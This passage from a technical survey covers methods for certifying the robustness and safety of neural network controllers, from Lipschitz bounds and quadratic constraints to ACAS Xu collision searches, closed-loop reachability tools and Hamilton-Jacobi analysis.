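The small-gain theorem doesn't apply directly to this plant, which has no finite gain on its own. The usual remedy is to treat part of the controller as part of the plant. If u = −1.1·x + r(x), the combined plant is x(k+1) = r(x(k)), and its gain from r to x is 1. The theorem then guarantees stability for any remainder r with a gain below 1. For linear controllers, this is the full range from 0.1 to 2.1. Splitting off −0.9·x likewise recovers the full range for the stable plant. With several state variables and a single motor, no such split cancels the whole plant, so the result usually remains somewhat conservative.

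### Quadratic constraints

The sector condition is an example of a quadratic constraint, an inequality built from squares and products of a component's inputs and outputs. A limit L on gain is another example, since it means that an input v and its output w satisfy L²·v² − w² ≥ 0. The units of a ReLU network also satisfy a quadratic constraint. When the input of a ReLU changes by d, its output changes by some amount p between 0 and d, so p·(d − p) ≥ 0.

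The proof for the stable plant follows a general recipe:

1. Describe each difficult component by quadratic constraints that it always satisfies.
2. Write the claim as a quadratic expression that must not be negative.
3. Find multipliers, none of them negative, such that the claim minus the multiplied constraints is a sum of squares.

In the example, the multiplier was 20/19. For larger systems, step 3 becomes a linear matrix inequality, which requires that a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknown multipliers has no negative eigenvalues (or no positive ones, depending on the sign convention). A semidefinite program can search for multipliers that satisfy it.

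Some components satisfy such an inequality only when it is summed over time. A component that delays a signal by an unknown number of steps can output more than it receives at one step, but not over the whole run. In 1997, Megretski and Rantzer brought many such descriptions together in the framework of integral quadratic constraints, which apply to totals over time and can weight some frequencies more than others. Roughly, their theorem proves a loop stable if the uncertain component satisfies one of these constraints and the plant satisfies the opposite one, with some margin, at every frequency. An engineer can therefore account for a delay, a motor that saturates and an unmodelled vibration in a single matrix inequality.

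Neural networks fit this framework well. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, point out that robust control theory has long concentrated on linear systems connected to simple nonlinear components, and a deep network has this structure. The drawback is that the method treats every ReLU as an uncertain component, although its behaviour is known exactly, so a proof also has to hold for any other component that satisfies the same constraint.

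### Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network

The simplest bound on L is the product of the layers' largest amplifications. For the small network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), the largest amplification of each layer is √2, so the bound is 2, while the true value of L is 1.

Quadratic constraints give the exact answer. If x changes by d, and the two units change by p and q, the output changes by p − q, and

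d² − (p − q)² = 2·p(d − p) + 2·q(d − q) + (d − p − q)²

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input. The improvement comes from using the same d for both units, as linear bounds do when they keep the dependence on x.

Fazlyab and colleagues automate this search with a method called LipSDP. One version uses a multiplier for every unit, and a faster version with looser bounds uses one for every layer. On networks with five hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, the per-unit version gave tighter bounds than the two earlier methods they tested. Training for robustness lowered the bound.

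They report that their bounds almost coincide with the true constants, but this is less certain. They compare the bounds with the amplification of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower limit on L, though it isn't always a lower limit for ReLU networks. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its constant is 1, but the product's amplification is 2.

Run time grows quickly with layer width. The version with one multiplier per unit took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. It also took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 hidden layers and 50,000 units, but only because Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks of five layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds, which makes the final bound looser.

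A further version, meant to be the most accurate, is unsound. It added constraints linking pairs of units, on the grounds that all units use the same activation function. Other researchers found a counterexample, and Revay and colleagues later explained the mistake. Suppose one ReLU has an input of 5 and another an input of −5, and both inputs rise by 1. The first output rises by 1 and the second doesn't change. The paired constraint requires equal input changes to cause equal output changes, which is guaranteed only if the units start from the same value. The two versions without paired constraints are unaffected.

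A bound over a limited region can be much tighter than one over all possible inputs, because many ReLUs are always active or always inactive within the region and so behave linearly. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) first computes limits on the input of every unit, then uses them in the matrix inequality. For one picture of a digit, this reduced the bound from 14.4 to 6.75 and raised the certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.028 to 0.059. Both radii include the division by √d described earlier, where √d is 28 for these pictures.

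### Using the same tools on a closed loop

Hashemi and colleagues can switch from a classifier to a controller by changing one block of their matrix inequality. The claim then changes from "the output changes by at most L times the input change" to "an energy-like function of the state doesn't increase". Their example is a plant with a position and a speed, in which deviations grow by a fifth at every step without control. The controller has two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and imitates an optimisation-based controller. Position and speed may each range from −5 to 5, and commands from −1 to 1.

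Hashemi and colleagues certified an ellipse that the state never leaves. The ellipse lies inside a square from −0.67 to 0.67, which covers less than 2% of the allowed area. This comparison is a little unfair, because no command can recover a speed above 2.5, but it suggests how much a proof of this kind can leave out.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak published a closely related stability test in the same year. It also limits the input of each unit to a region, which narrows the sector. For example, the activation function tanh(v) lies between 0 and v for all positive v, but between 0.76·v and v when v is between 0 and 1. Their semidefinite program returns an ellipse of starting states from which the loop converges to its target. A second version adds integral quadratic constraints to account for imperfections of the plant, such as delays and unmodelled dynamics. They demonstrated the test on an inverted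 pendulum and on steering a car with an uncertain actuator.

Another approach keeps the structure of the small-gain argument but replaces the Lipschitz constant with bounds from a neural network verifier. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, consider an attacker who can falsify the measurements at every step, without end:

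1. Assume a limit on how far the measurements can stray from zero.
2. Use a verifier to bound the network's command for all measurements within that limit.
3. Calculate the largest measurement that such commands and the attacker could produce together.
4. If it stays within the assumed limit, a machine that starts at rest can never exceed the limit. Otherwise, raise the limit and repeat.

For unstable plants, they first split off a linear part of the controller, as with −1.1·x above. They prove that this method succeeds whenever the test based on the Lipschitz constant does.

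The test case was a rod balanced on a cart, with a network of 16 units per hidden layer. The Lipschitz test tolerated errors of at most 0.014 degrees in the measured angle, however far the rod was allowed to lean. With the rod allowed to lean by 0.7 degrees, the new method tolerated errors 5.3 times as large, about 0.074 degrees. A common 12-bit angle sensor divides the circle into steps of 0.088 degrees, so its rounding error can reach 0.044 degrees, which is within the new method's limit but not the Lipschitz test's.

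The advantage may be even larger than it looks. Wang and colleagues had no tight upper bound on the Lipschitz constant they needed, so they estimated it from samples, which can only make the older test look better. However, the comparison used a linear model of the cart and rod without model errors. The method also proves only that the angle stays within limits, not that the rod returns to upright, though the rod can't come fully to rest under an attacker who never stops.

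They also built an attack from the theory of gain. The attacker chooses the sign of each error so that the errors' effects on the angle add up at one chosen moment. With errors of about 0.07 degrees, this tilted the rod by 0.44 degrees. In a million steps with random errors of the same size, the largest tilt was 0.07 degrees, because the effects of random errors mostly cancel. Relying on the random test would therefore have underestimated the worst case by a factor of six.

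### Networks with a built-in bound

Fazlyab and colleagues analyse a network after training. Enforcing a Lipschitz bound during training is harder, because the weights must still satisfy the matrix inequality after every update. Revay and colleagues report that an earlier attempt made training almost 50 times slower.

Revay and colleagues' own solution removes the constraint by using the fact that VᵀV has no negative eigenvalues for any matrix V. They let training choose V and a few other matrices freely, then calculate the network's weights from them so that the matrix inequality always holds. The bound is correct at every stage of training, and one pass through the data took about 15 seconds, roughly as long as without the bound. Their networks are equilibrium networks, which find the values of all hidden units by solving one equation and include ordinary layered networks as a special case.

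They tested the idea on handwritten digits, with attacks of up to 5 in Euclidean length:

| Network | Largest slope found | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bound | 239 | 2.1% | 48.8% |
| Bound of 5 | 2.9 | 1.8% | 46.4% |
| Bound of 1 | 0.87 | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| Bound of 0.2 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 14.4% |

A tighter bound helped against attacks but eventually reduced accuracy. However, the networks in the first two rows have almost the same error under attack, although their largest slopes differ by a factor of about 80. The steepest part of a network may lie far from any real picture, where it does no harm. The attack also took only a single step, so stronger attacks might show a larger difference between the two networks.

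*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) extends the method to networks with memory, whose output depends on both past and present inputs. All networks of this type are contracting, which means that two copies given the same inputs converge to the same behaviour even if they start in different states. The designer can also limit the incremental gain over time or impose other integral quadratic constraints.

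In one test, the networks learned to predict the vibrations of an F-16 fighter jet from recordings made while a device shook its wing. Each network had about 118,000 parameters. The error is relative to the size of the true signal:

| Guaranteed limit on incremental gain | Largest ratio found by attack | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
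| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| no fixed limit | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The attacks came close to the smaller limits, so those guarantees are nearly tight. The networks were typically about a tenth as sensitive as an ordinary recurrent network. With a loose limit, they also predicted slightly better than an LSTM, a widely used network with memory, but tightening the limit from 100 to 10 nearly doubled the error. A real aircraft amplifies some vibrations strongly, and a model with a low gain can't reproduce that.

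Revay and colleagues also use these networks in controllers for linear plants. The controller includes a model of the plant, and the network receives only the difference between the measured output and the model's prediction. If the model is exact, the network's commands don't affect this difference, so there is no feedback loop through the network and any contracting network keeps the plant stable. In their example, this allowed a network with 500 hidden units to react strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones while keeping its commands within fixed limits, whereas a linear controller has to react in proportion to the disturbance.

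If the model is wrong, some of the network's commands return to it through the prediction error, which closes the loop again. The small-gain theorem then limits the product of the network's gain and the gain of the model error. Here a low Lipschitz constant does make the controller more robust, because a separate linear part stabilises the plant.

### Optimal controllers without margins

Control engineering has also produced systems that perform well but break easily. A linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. It uses the full state and is very robust. In continuous time, a loop with a single motor stays stable even if the motor is a hundred times as strong as in the model, or only just over half as strong. When the sensors are noisy and measure only part of the state, the optimal design adds an estimator. Engineers call this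 combination linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG.

In 1978, John Doyle published a short paper on what stability margins LQG controllers guarantee. Its abstract reads "There are none." His counterexample is a plant with two state variables. Let q be the weight on deviations in the cost, and σ the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. If the actuator's true strength is c times the modelled one, the loop is unstable whenever

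c > 1 + 1/(f·d), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, so an actuator just over 1% too strong destabilises the machine, as does one more than 8% too weak, by a similar condition. With q = σ = 10,000, the limits shrink to about 0.01% and 1%, although the controller is still optimal for the plant in the model.

The resemblance to accurate but fragile classifiers is real. In both cases, the designer minimises an average over assumed conditions, and the result has no guarantee against small departures from them. There are also important differences:

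- Doyle changed the plant, permanently, while an adversarial example changes one input. A closer match in machine learning would be a camera whose colours are slightly off in every picture. The LQG criterion already accounts for random sensor noise, the nearest thing to an altered input.
- Doyle proved that some LQG controllers are fragile, not that all are. An engineer can calculate the margin of a particular design and often finds it acceptable. Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast, found adversarial examples for every network they tried, but this was an observation rather than a theorem.
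- The result doesn't show that good average performance requires fragility, since the LQR is optimal for its own problem and has large margins.

Control engineers, and later machine learning researchers, responded by designing for the worst case. H-infinity control, developed in the 1980s, minimises the largest gain from disturbances to errors instead of an average cost. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst inputs an attack can find. For linear plants, engineers can compute the worst case exactly, but an attack on a neural network may miss it.

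### Training for certified performance

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) combine these traditions in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*. They train a controller to limit the effect of disturbances on a partly unknown plant. A typical requirement is that, when the system starts at the target, the total squared error stays below γ² times the total squared disturbance, which limits the closed loop's gain to γ. This bound must hold for every version of the unknown component that satisfies a given quadratic constraint.

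During training, an attack searches for combinations of state, disturbance and component output that violate the requirement, and the controller learns from them. A second network learns an energy-like function that serves as the proof. After training, the verifier α,β-CROWN checks both networks.

Junnarkar and colleagues differ from earlier methods mainly in using quadratic constraints only for the unknown parts of the system. The verifier works with the exact equations of the network and the known part of the plant, so it doesn't have to allow for other functions with similar slopes. If all we know about a component is that its gain is at most γ, they represent its output as any vector up to γ times as long as its input, and the verifier searches over those vectors too.

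In two numerical examples, the method of Junnarkar and colleagues certified regions of the state space with up to 78 times the volume of those certified by a method based purely on matrix inequalities. For a plant with two state variables, a factor of 78 would mean a region nearly nine times as wide in each direction, and for a plant with four, about three times as wide. Some of the gain may come from the proof function, which is a neural network in their method but can only be quadratic in the matrix method.

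### Where the correspondence fails

Lipschitz bounds multiply when components form a chain. If one component amplifies changes by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the chain amplifies them by at most 6. This rule doesn't show whether a feedback loop is stable. For example, the plant x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + u(k) is stable on its own, but adding the controller u(k) = 0.2·x(k) gives x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k), which diverges, even though the controller's Lipschitz constant is only 0.2. Certifying each component separately therefore doesn't guarantee stability unless the certificates also satisfy a condition on the loop.

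Stability has no counterpart in classification. Every ReLU network with finite weights has a finite Lipschitz constant, so a classifier has some certified radius, however small, at every input where the correct label scores highest. A closed loop, however, may have no finite gain, and a small change in one parameter can move it from a finite gain to an infinite one, as a 1% change does in Doyle's example.

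The uncertainty in a machine also tends to have structure. Suppose an error in motor A disturbs motor B with a gain of 10, but B has no effect on A. There is no loop between them, so the errors can't amplify each other, whatever their size. If an engineer treats both errors as one block with a limited gain, that block could also contain a path from B back to A, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors with a gain below 0.1. Control engineers developed the structured singular value to use such information, including which errors belong to separate physical parts. An ℓp ball around an image has no comparable structure, since the attacker can change all the pixels in any combination.

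Finally, a gain requires a way to measure the size of an output. This is possible for motor commands, where an error of 1% is less serious than an error of 50%. Class labels have no such measure, because they jump from one value to another and mistaking a wolf for a dog is as wrong as mistaking it for a lorry. The Lipschitz certificate measures the classifier's scores instead, but their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the Lipschitz constant L by ten and leaves every label the same, so only the ratio of margin to L is meaningful. For a controller, L is meaningful by itself, since multiplying the commands by ten changes what the machine does.

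## Following the closed loop over time

Suppose two aircraft are flying straight at each other. The collision-avoidance system on one of them advises a strong left turn for one second, then alternates between strong right and strong left turns every two seconds. Each advisory is reasonable by itself, because a turn to either side would avoid the intruder, and each satisfies the ACAS Xu requirement not to report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead and approaching. But the aircraft's heading never moves more than three degrees from straight ahead, so it still hits the intruder. Conversely, a bad advisory may do no harm if the next one corrects it. To prove that the aircraft miss each other, a verifier has to follow the aircraft and the network together over time.

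### Searching backwards from a collision

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the 45 prototype networks in this way. It defines an unsafe encounter as one that starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, and ends with them less than 500 feet apart horizontally and with no vertical separation. Most starting positions never lead to a collision, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions, which lie within a 500-foot circle that covers only about 1/15,000 of the area within the system's range.

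They also changed the system slightly, so that it rounds the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network. The network can then receive only a limited number of different inputs, and the search can run it on each one. This works for a network of any size or design, but only if it has few inputs. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the collision states into cells 500 feet wide, covering 100 feet per second of each aircraft's speed and 1.5 degrees of heading. Including the five possible latest advisories and two kinds of vertical motion, this gives 1,267,200 cases.
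2. Take one case, in which the latest advisory was, for example, "weak left", and move both aircraft back by one second. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the set of earlier states can be calculated exactly.
3. The advisory before that one determines which network was in use. For each of the five possibilities, run the network on every rounded state in the earlier set, and keep only the states for which it advises "weak left".
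4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter ends in this cell. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet apart, the rounded system has an unsafe encounter.

Bak and Tran then replay each unsafe encounter without rounding, using the original networks. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, Bak and Tran make the cells smaller and search again. They prove that this procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

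### Collisions under ideal conditions

The analysis assumes that both aircraft fly at constant speed, that the intruder flies straight, and that the ownship has perfect sensors and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Even so, the search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks allowed a near collision.

In one such encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but it's already too late. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this. In a more worrying encounter, the intruder is catching up from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from its path. The system then turns the ownship back into that path, leading to a collision that would not have happened without the system. In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches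 from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the direction to the intruder jumps from −π to π, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the cause.

They proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second or faster. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system.

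The ideal assumptions make the counterexamples more convincing, because a slow pilot or a noisy sensor can't have caused them. The same assumptions also weaken the proof, which doesn't cover an intruder that turns or a pilot who hesitates. The proof also applies only to the rounded system and checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, fast enough to cross the whole 1,000-foot collision circle between checks. The networks come from an early prototype, so these results don't establish whether the final ACAS Xu is safe.

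Random simulation would have missed many of these encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, and found about 17 near collisions per batch. The ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these near collisions, while the backward search found a case at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the simulations produced about one near collision in every 14 batches.

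### Enclosing the motion step by step

Most tools for closed loops work forwards from a given set of starting states to compute the reachable set, and they don't round the controller's inputs. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that calculating even one step exactly is typically intractable. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) points out that for many nonlinear systems, no algorithm can solve the exact problem in general. The tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the true one.

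A digital controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between. The calculation follows the same rhythm:

1. Start with a set that contains all the starting states.
2. Use bound propagation to enclose every command that the network can give for a state in this set.
3. Hold the command constant and enclose the plant's motion until the next reading, including all the moments in between.
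4. Compare this enclosure with the forbidden region.
5. Use the enclosure at the end of the period as the new starting set, and repeat until the time limit.

Step 3 is difficult because the plant moves continuously, so no formula simply gives its next state. A common solution is to guess an enclosure and then check it. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and falls at a rate equal to its own value, and we want to enclose it for a tenth of a second. We guess that x stays between 0.8 and 1. If so, it falls at a rate of at most 1, so it loses at most 0.1 and stays between 0.9 and 1. That range lies inside the guess, which proves that the true motion does too. If the range had fallen outside the guess, we would have needed a larger guess or a shorter time.

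If the over-approximation never touches the forbidden region, the machine is safe up to the time limit. If it does, the result is undecided, because the true reachable set may be smaller. To refute a specification, a tool needs either an actual trajectory that violates it or an inner approximation, which is a set guaranteed to lie inside the true reachable set.

### How the error grows

The enclosure at the end of each period includes some states that the machine can't reach. The analysis of the next period starts from the whole enclosure, so the errors accumulate.

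A rotation shows how quickly this can happen. When a square centred on the origin, with sides parallel to the axes, rotates by 45 degrees, its corners land on the axes, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If a tool replaces the rotated square with this box and repeats the process at every step, the width grows by a factor of √2 each time. After 20 steps, the box is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as wide as the original square and covers about a million times the area, although the true set is still a square of the original size.

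This growth is called the wrapping effect. It depends on both the motion and how often the tool draws a new box. Over a quarter turn, a single step of 90 degrees causes no growth, two steps of 45 degrees double the width, and 90 steps of one degree multiply it by 4.7. A controller that acts more often can therefore be harder to verify. Rotations are common in control. The state of a swinging pendulum, for example, circles in the plane of angle and speed.

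*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) measured the effect on a simulated rover with a neural controller. It compared its own grid-based method with the tool NNV 2.0, configured to draw a new box at every step. Both methods calculated the states from which the rover might hit an obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid-based method's for a time limit of 0.5 seconds, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

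### Keeping track of dependencies

A zonotope, unlike a box, can represent how its coordinates relate to each other. It is a star set, as in NNV, whose points have the form c + t₁·v₁ + … + tₘ·vₘ, where the only condition on the t's is that each lies between −1 and 1. The square has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Turning it by 45 degrees changes them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which describe the turned square exactly, so even twenty turns cause no error.

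Like linear bounds, zonotopes preserve the link between the state and the command. If the pendulum's angle is 0.1·t₁, the same t₁ appears in the command and in the effect of gravity, so the two partly cancel. A tool that bounds the plant and the controller separately and adds the results loses this link, as *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) points out for linear plants.

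Nonlinear operations still cause errors. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output is within 0.25 of 0.5·z + 0.25. Each such unit adds a new direction at every step to represent this uncertainty. Tools eventually have to merge the smaller directions, usually into a box, which brings back some of the wrapping effect.

Other representations retain more information:

- **Polynomial zonotopes** also allow products and powers of the t's. They can represent the curve (t, t²) exactly, whereas an ordinary zonotope that contains this curve also contains a good deal of the area around it.
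- **Taylor models** describe the state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial omits. For the quantity that falls at a rate equal to its value, the polynomial is x₀·(1 − t + t²/2). If x₀ is between 0.9 and 1.1, the error over a tenth of a second is less than 0.0002. The interval still suffers from wrapping, but it starts out very small. The drawback is that the number of terms in a full polynomial grows quickly with the number of state variables and the degree.
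- **Hybrid zonotopes** add variables that can only be −1 or 1, which makes it possible to represent a ReLU network exactly. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses them to follow linear plants under neural control. A network with 100 ReLUs needs 100 of these variables, and each time step uses the network again, so 20 steps need about 2,000. The number of cases to check can double with every one of them.

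### What splitting costs

A tool can also divide the starting set into smaller pieces and follow each one separately. This helps because the errors in nonlinear operations, such as products, shrink faster than the pieces do.

The number of pieces depends on how many state variables the tool has to split. One ARCH competition benchmark is a quadrotor with 12 state variables, six of which can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The tool JuliaReach could complete the proof only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, which took about ten seconds. Covering the full set would take 100⁶, or a trillion, pieces of that size. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, needed only 1,024 because its enclosures were tight enough to work with much larger pieces.

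### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models for the plant with the bounds of α,β-CROWN for the network. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, while immrax uses intervals and polytopes. In the table, a time means the tool proved the specification, and a dash means the report lists no result.

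| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, stay in region | 4 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s | – |
| Same cart, reach target (tanh controller) | 4 | 2.4 s | 5.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.04 s |
| Same cart, reach target (sigmoid controller) | 4 | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.04 s |
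| Simple car | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s | violated |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | violated | violated | violated | – |
| Airplane | 12 | violated | violated | violated | – |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | 3 proved, 5 violated | 3 proved, 5 violated | 2 proved, 2 violated | – |
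| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s | contradictory |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved | – |
| Navigation, robustly trained controller | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Cart and pole (CartPole) | 4 | 227 s, smaller starting set | undecided | – | – |

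The organisers deliberately don't rank the tools, perhaps because relative performance varies by benchmark. In the table, CORA was about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor but couldn't prove or disprove the property for the "less robust" double pendulum, which two other tools proved. Developers also tune their settings for each benchmark, so the times don't show how a tool would perform on a new problem.

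immrax in effect solves a different problem, because it assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This explains why it found a violation for the single pendulum where the others found a proof. For attitude control, the competition report lists immrax's result as a violation in one place and describes it as a proof in another.

The tools refuted several specifications by finding trajectories that violate them. The airplane leaves its allowed region within 0.7 seconds if every uncertain quantity starts at its highest value. The "more robust" double pendulum fails while the "less robust" one passes, but they face different requirements. The first must keep all four state variables between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, and the second must keep them between −1.7 and 2 for one second.

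In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, the result depends on how the pilot responds. The system advises a climb or descent, and the pilot chooses among several accelerations that comply. For one starting descent rate, 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved the specification for a pilot who always picks the middle option but found a violation for one who always picks the option that brings the aircraft closer together.

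No tool has solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, although simulations suggest that its controller works. The spacecraft's speed has to stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The starting set also leaves very little room for error, since in its worst corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach solved an easier version in which the range of each starting velocity component was halved.

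CORA's result for the cart and pole also covers a reduced starting set. Each range is 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original four-dimensional volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the tool has to enclose 500 control periods in a row. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because of this high frequency.

Progress has been slow in some respects. The four returning tools settled essentially the same problems as in the previous edition, according to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). JuliaReach did, however, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers remain small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

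### The navigation task

The navigation benchmark tests whether training can make a closed loop easier to verify. A simulated robot has a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed v. Every 0.2 seconds, its controller chooses how fast the heading and the speed should change, each within ±1. The full specification is:

- At the start, x and y are each between 2.9 and 3.1, and θ and v are zero.
- At every moment from 0 to 6 seconds, the robot is outside the square where x and y are both between 1 and 2.
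- At 6 seconds, x and y are both between −0.5 and 0.5.

The obstacle lies directly between the start and the goal. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units. One learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. The other learned from whole sets of states, an approach related to certified training.

Robust training made the controller easier to verify with all three tools, though by very different amounts. CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly for the standard controller and took 412 seconds to verify it. It verified the robustly trained one in 2.3 seconds, faster by a factor of about 180. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the other, but its time fell only by a factor of six. JuliaReach could verify only the robustly trained controller. The benchmark includes only one controller of each kind and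 doesn't compare how well they drive, so it can't show whether the controller that was easier to verify also drove worse.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns a number to every state instead of following a set. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the failure region, negative inside it. The value V(x, t) is the smallest distance reached between time t and the time limit T, starting from state x, when the controller maximizes that smallest distance and the disturbance minimizes it. If V is positive, some controller can keep the machine safe whatever the disturbance does; otherwise, no controller can guarantee safety.

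For a car approaching a wall, the value has a simple formula. The car is p metres away and moving at v metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second squared, but an unknown slope can take away up to 1 of that. Braking as hard as possible on the worst slope, the car needs v²/8 metres to stop, so over a long enough time

V = p − v²/8

At 20 metres per second, the car can stop safely if it is more than 50 metres from the wall. At 50 metres or less, no controller can prevent it from reaching the wall on the worst slope.

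Unlike forward reachability, the method finds the largest possible safe set and allows for a disturbance that reacts to the controller's actions. It also provides a control strategy, which is to choose the command that raises V fastest.

Most machines have no such formula, so a computer calculates V on a grid of states, working backwards from the time limit. At the end, V(x, T) = l(x). For each earlier time step of length h,

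V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over commands u of min over disturbances w of V(x′, t + h) }

where x′ is the state that u and w lead to from x. The method used in practice solves an equivalent differential equation.

To verify an existing neural controller, we remove the maximum, because the network determines the command. Lin and colleagues also allow for errors in the state that the network receives. They use α,β-CROWN to bound the network's command at every grid point, then assume the worst command within those bounds. The resulting safe set may be too small, but it accounts for every error within the stated limits. For their rover, they used a grid of 100 million combinations of state and time. Computing the network bounds took about 30 minutes, and computing the values took about 20 seconds. In a related test with the grid-based controller that the network imitates, simulating 10,000 random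 trajectories from every grid state missed many of the unsafe states.

The rover drives in the dark to save energy, and its position error grows by 0.1 metres every second until it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues calculated how long it could safely drive from each state before it needed the lights.

The grid limits the method to machines with few state variables. With 100 points per variable and four bytes per value, storing a single copy of V requires:

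| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 4 MB |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 40 GB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4,000 GB |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ GB |

Six variables are possible with a coarser grid, since 50 points per variable require about 62 GB. With more variables, even a very coarse grid soon becomes too large. A coarse grid is also less accurate, and a strict proof has to account for the error between grid points.

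A neural network can replace the grid. It learns a function that approximately satisfies the same equation at states sampled during training. Its size doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of variables, but the result is no longer guaranteed. If the learned value at some state is 0.2 and the true value is −0.1, the network classifies an unsafe state as safe, and a low average training error doesn't rule this out. Testing random states can show that such mistakes are probably rare. A proof requires a bound on the error everywhere, or a verifier that checks the learned function over the whole region. Lin and colleagues mention learned methods only as a way to scale their own approach in future.

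### Reachability inside training and planning

Engineers usually run reachability tools after finishing a controller. If the proof fails, they have to retrain the controller and try again. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a reachability tool fast enough to use during training and while a robot is moving.

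DiffReach alternates between the network and the plant, as in the procedure above, but limits the polynomials in its Taylor models to linear terms and a few quadratic ones. Every set then takes the same amount of data to describe, so a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. The network's bounds have the same linear form, which lets the tool pass sets between the network and the plant without turning them into boxes. DiffReach can also calculate how a small change in a network's weights or in a planned action would change the size of the reachable set. Training can use this to shrink the set, and a planner can use it to choose safer actions.

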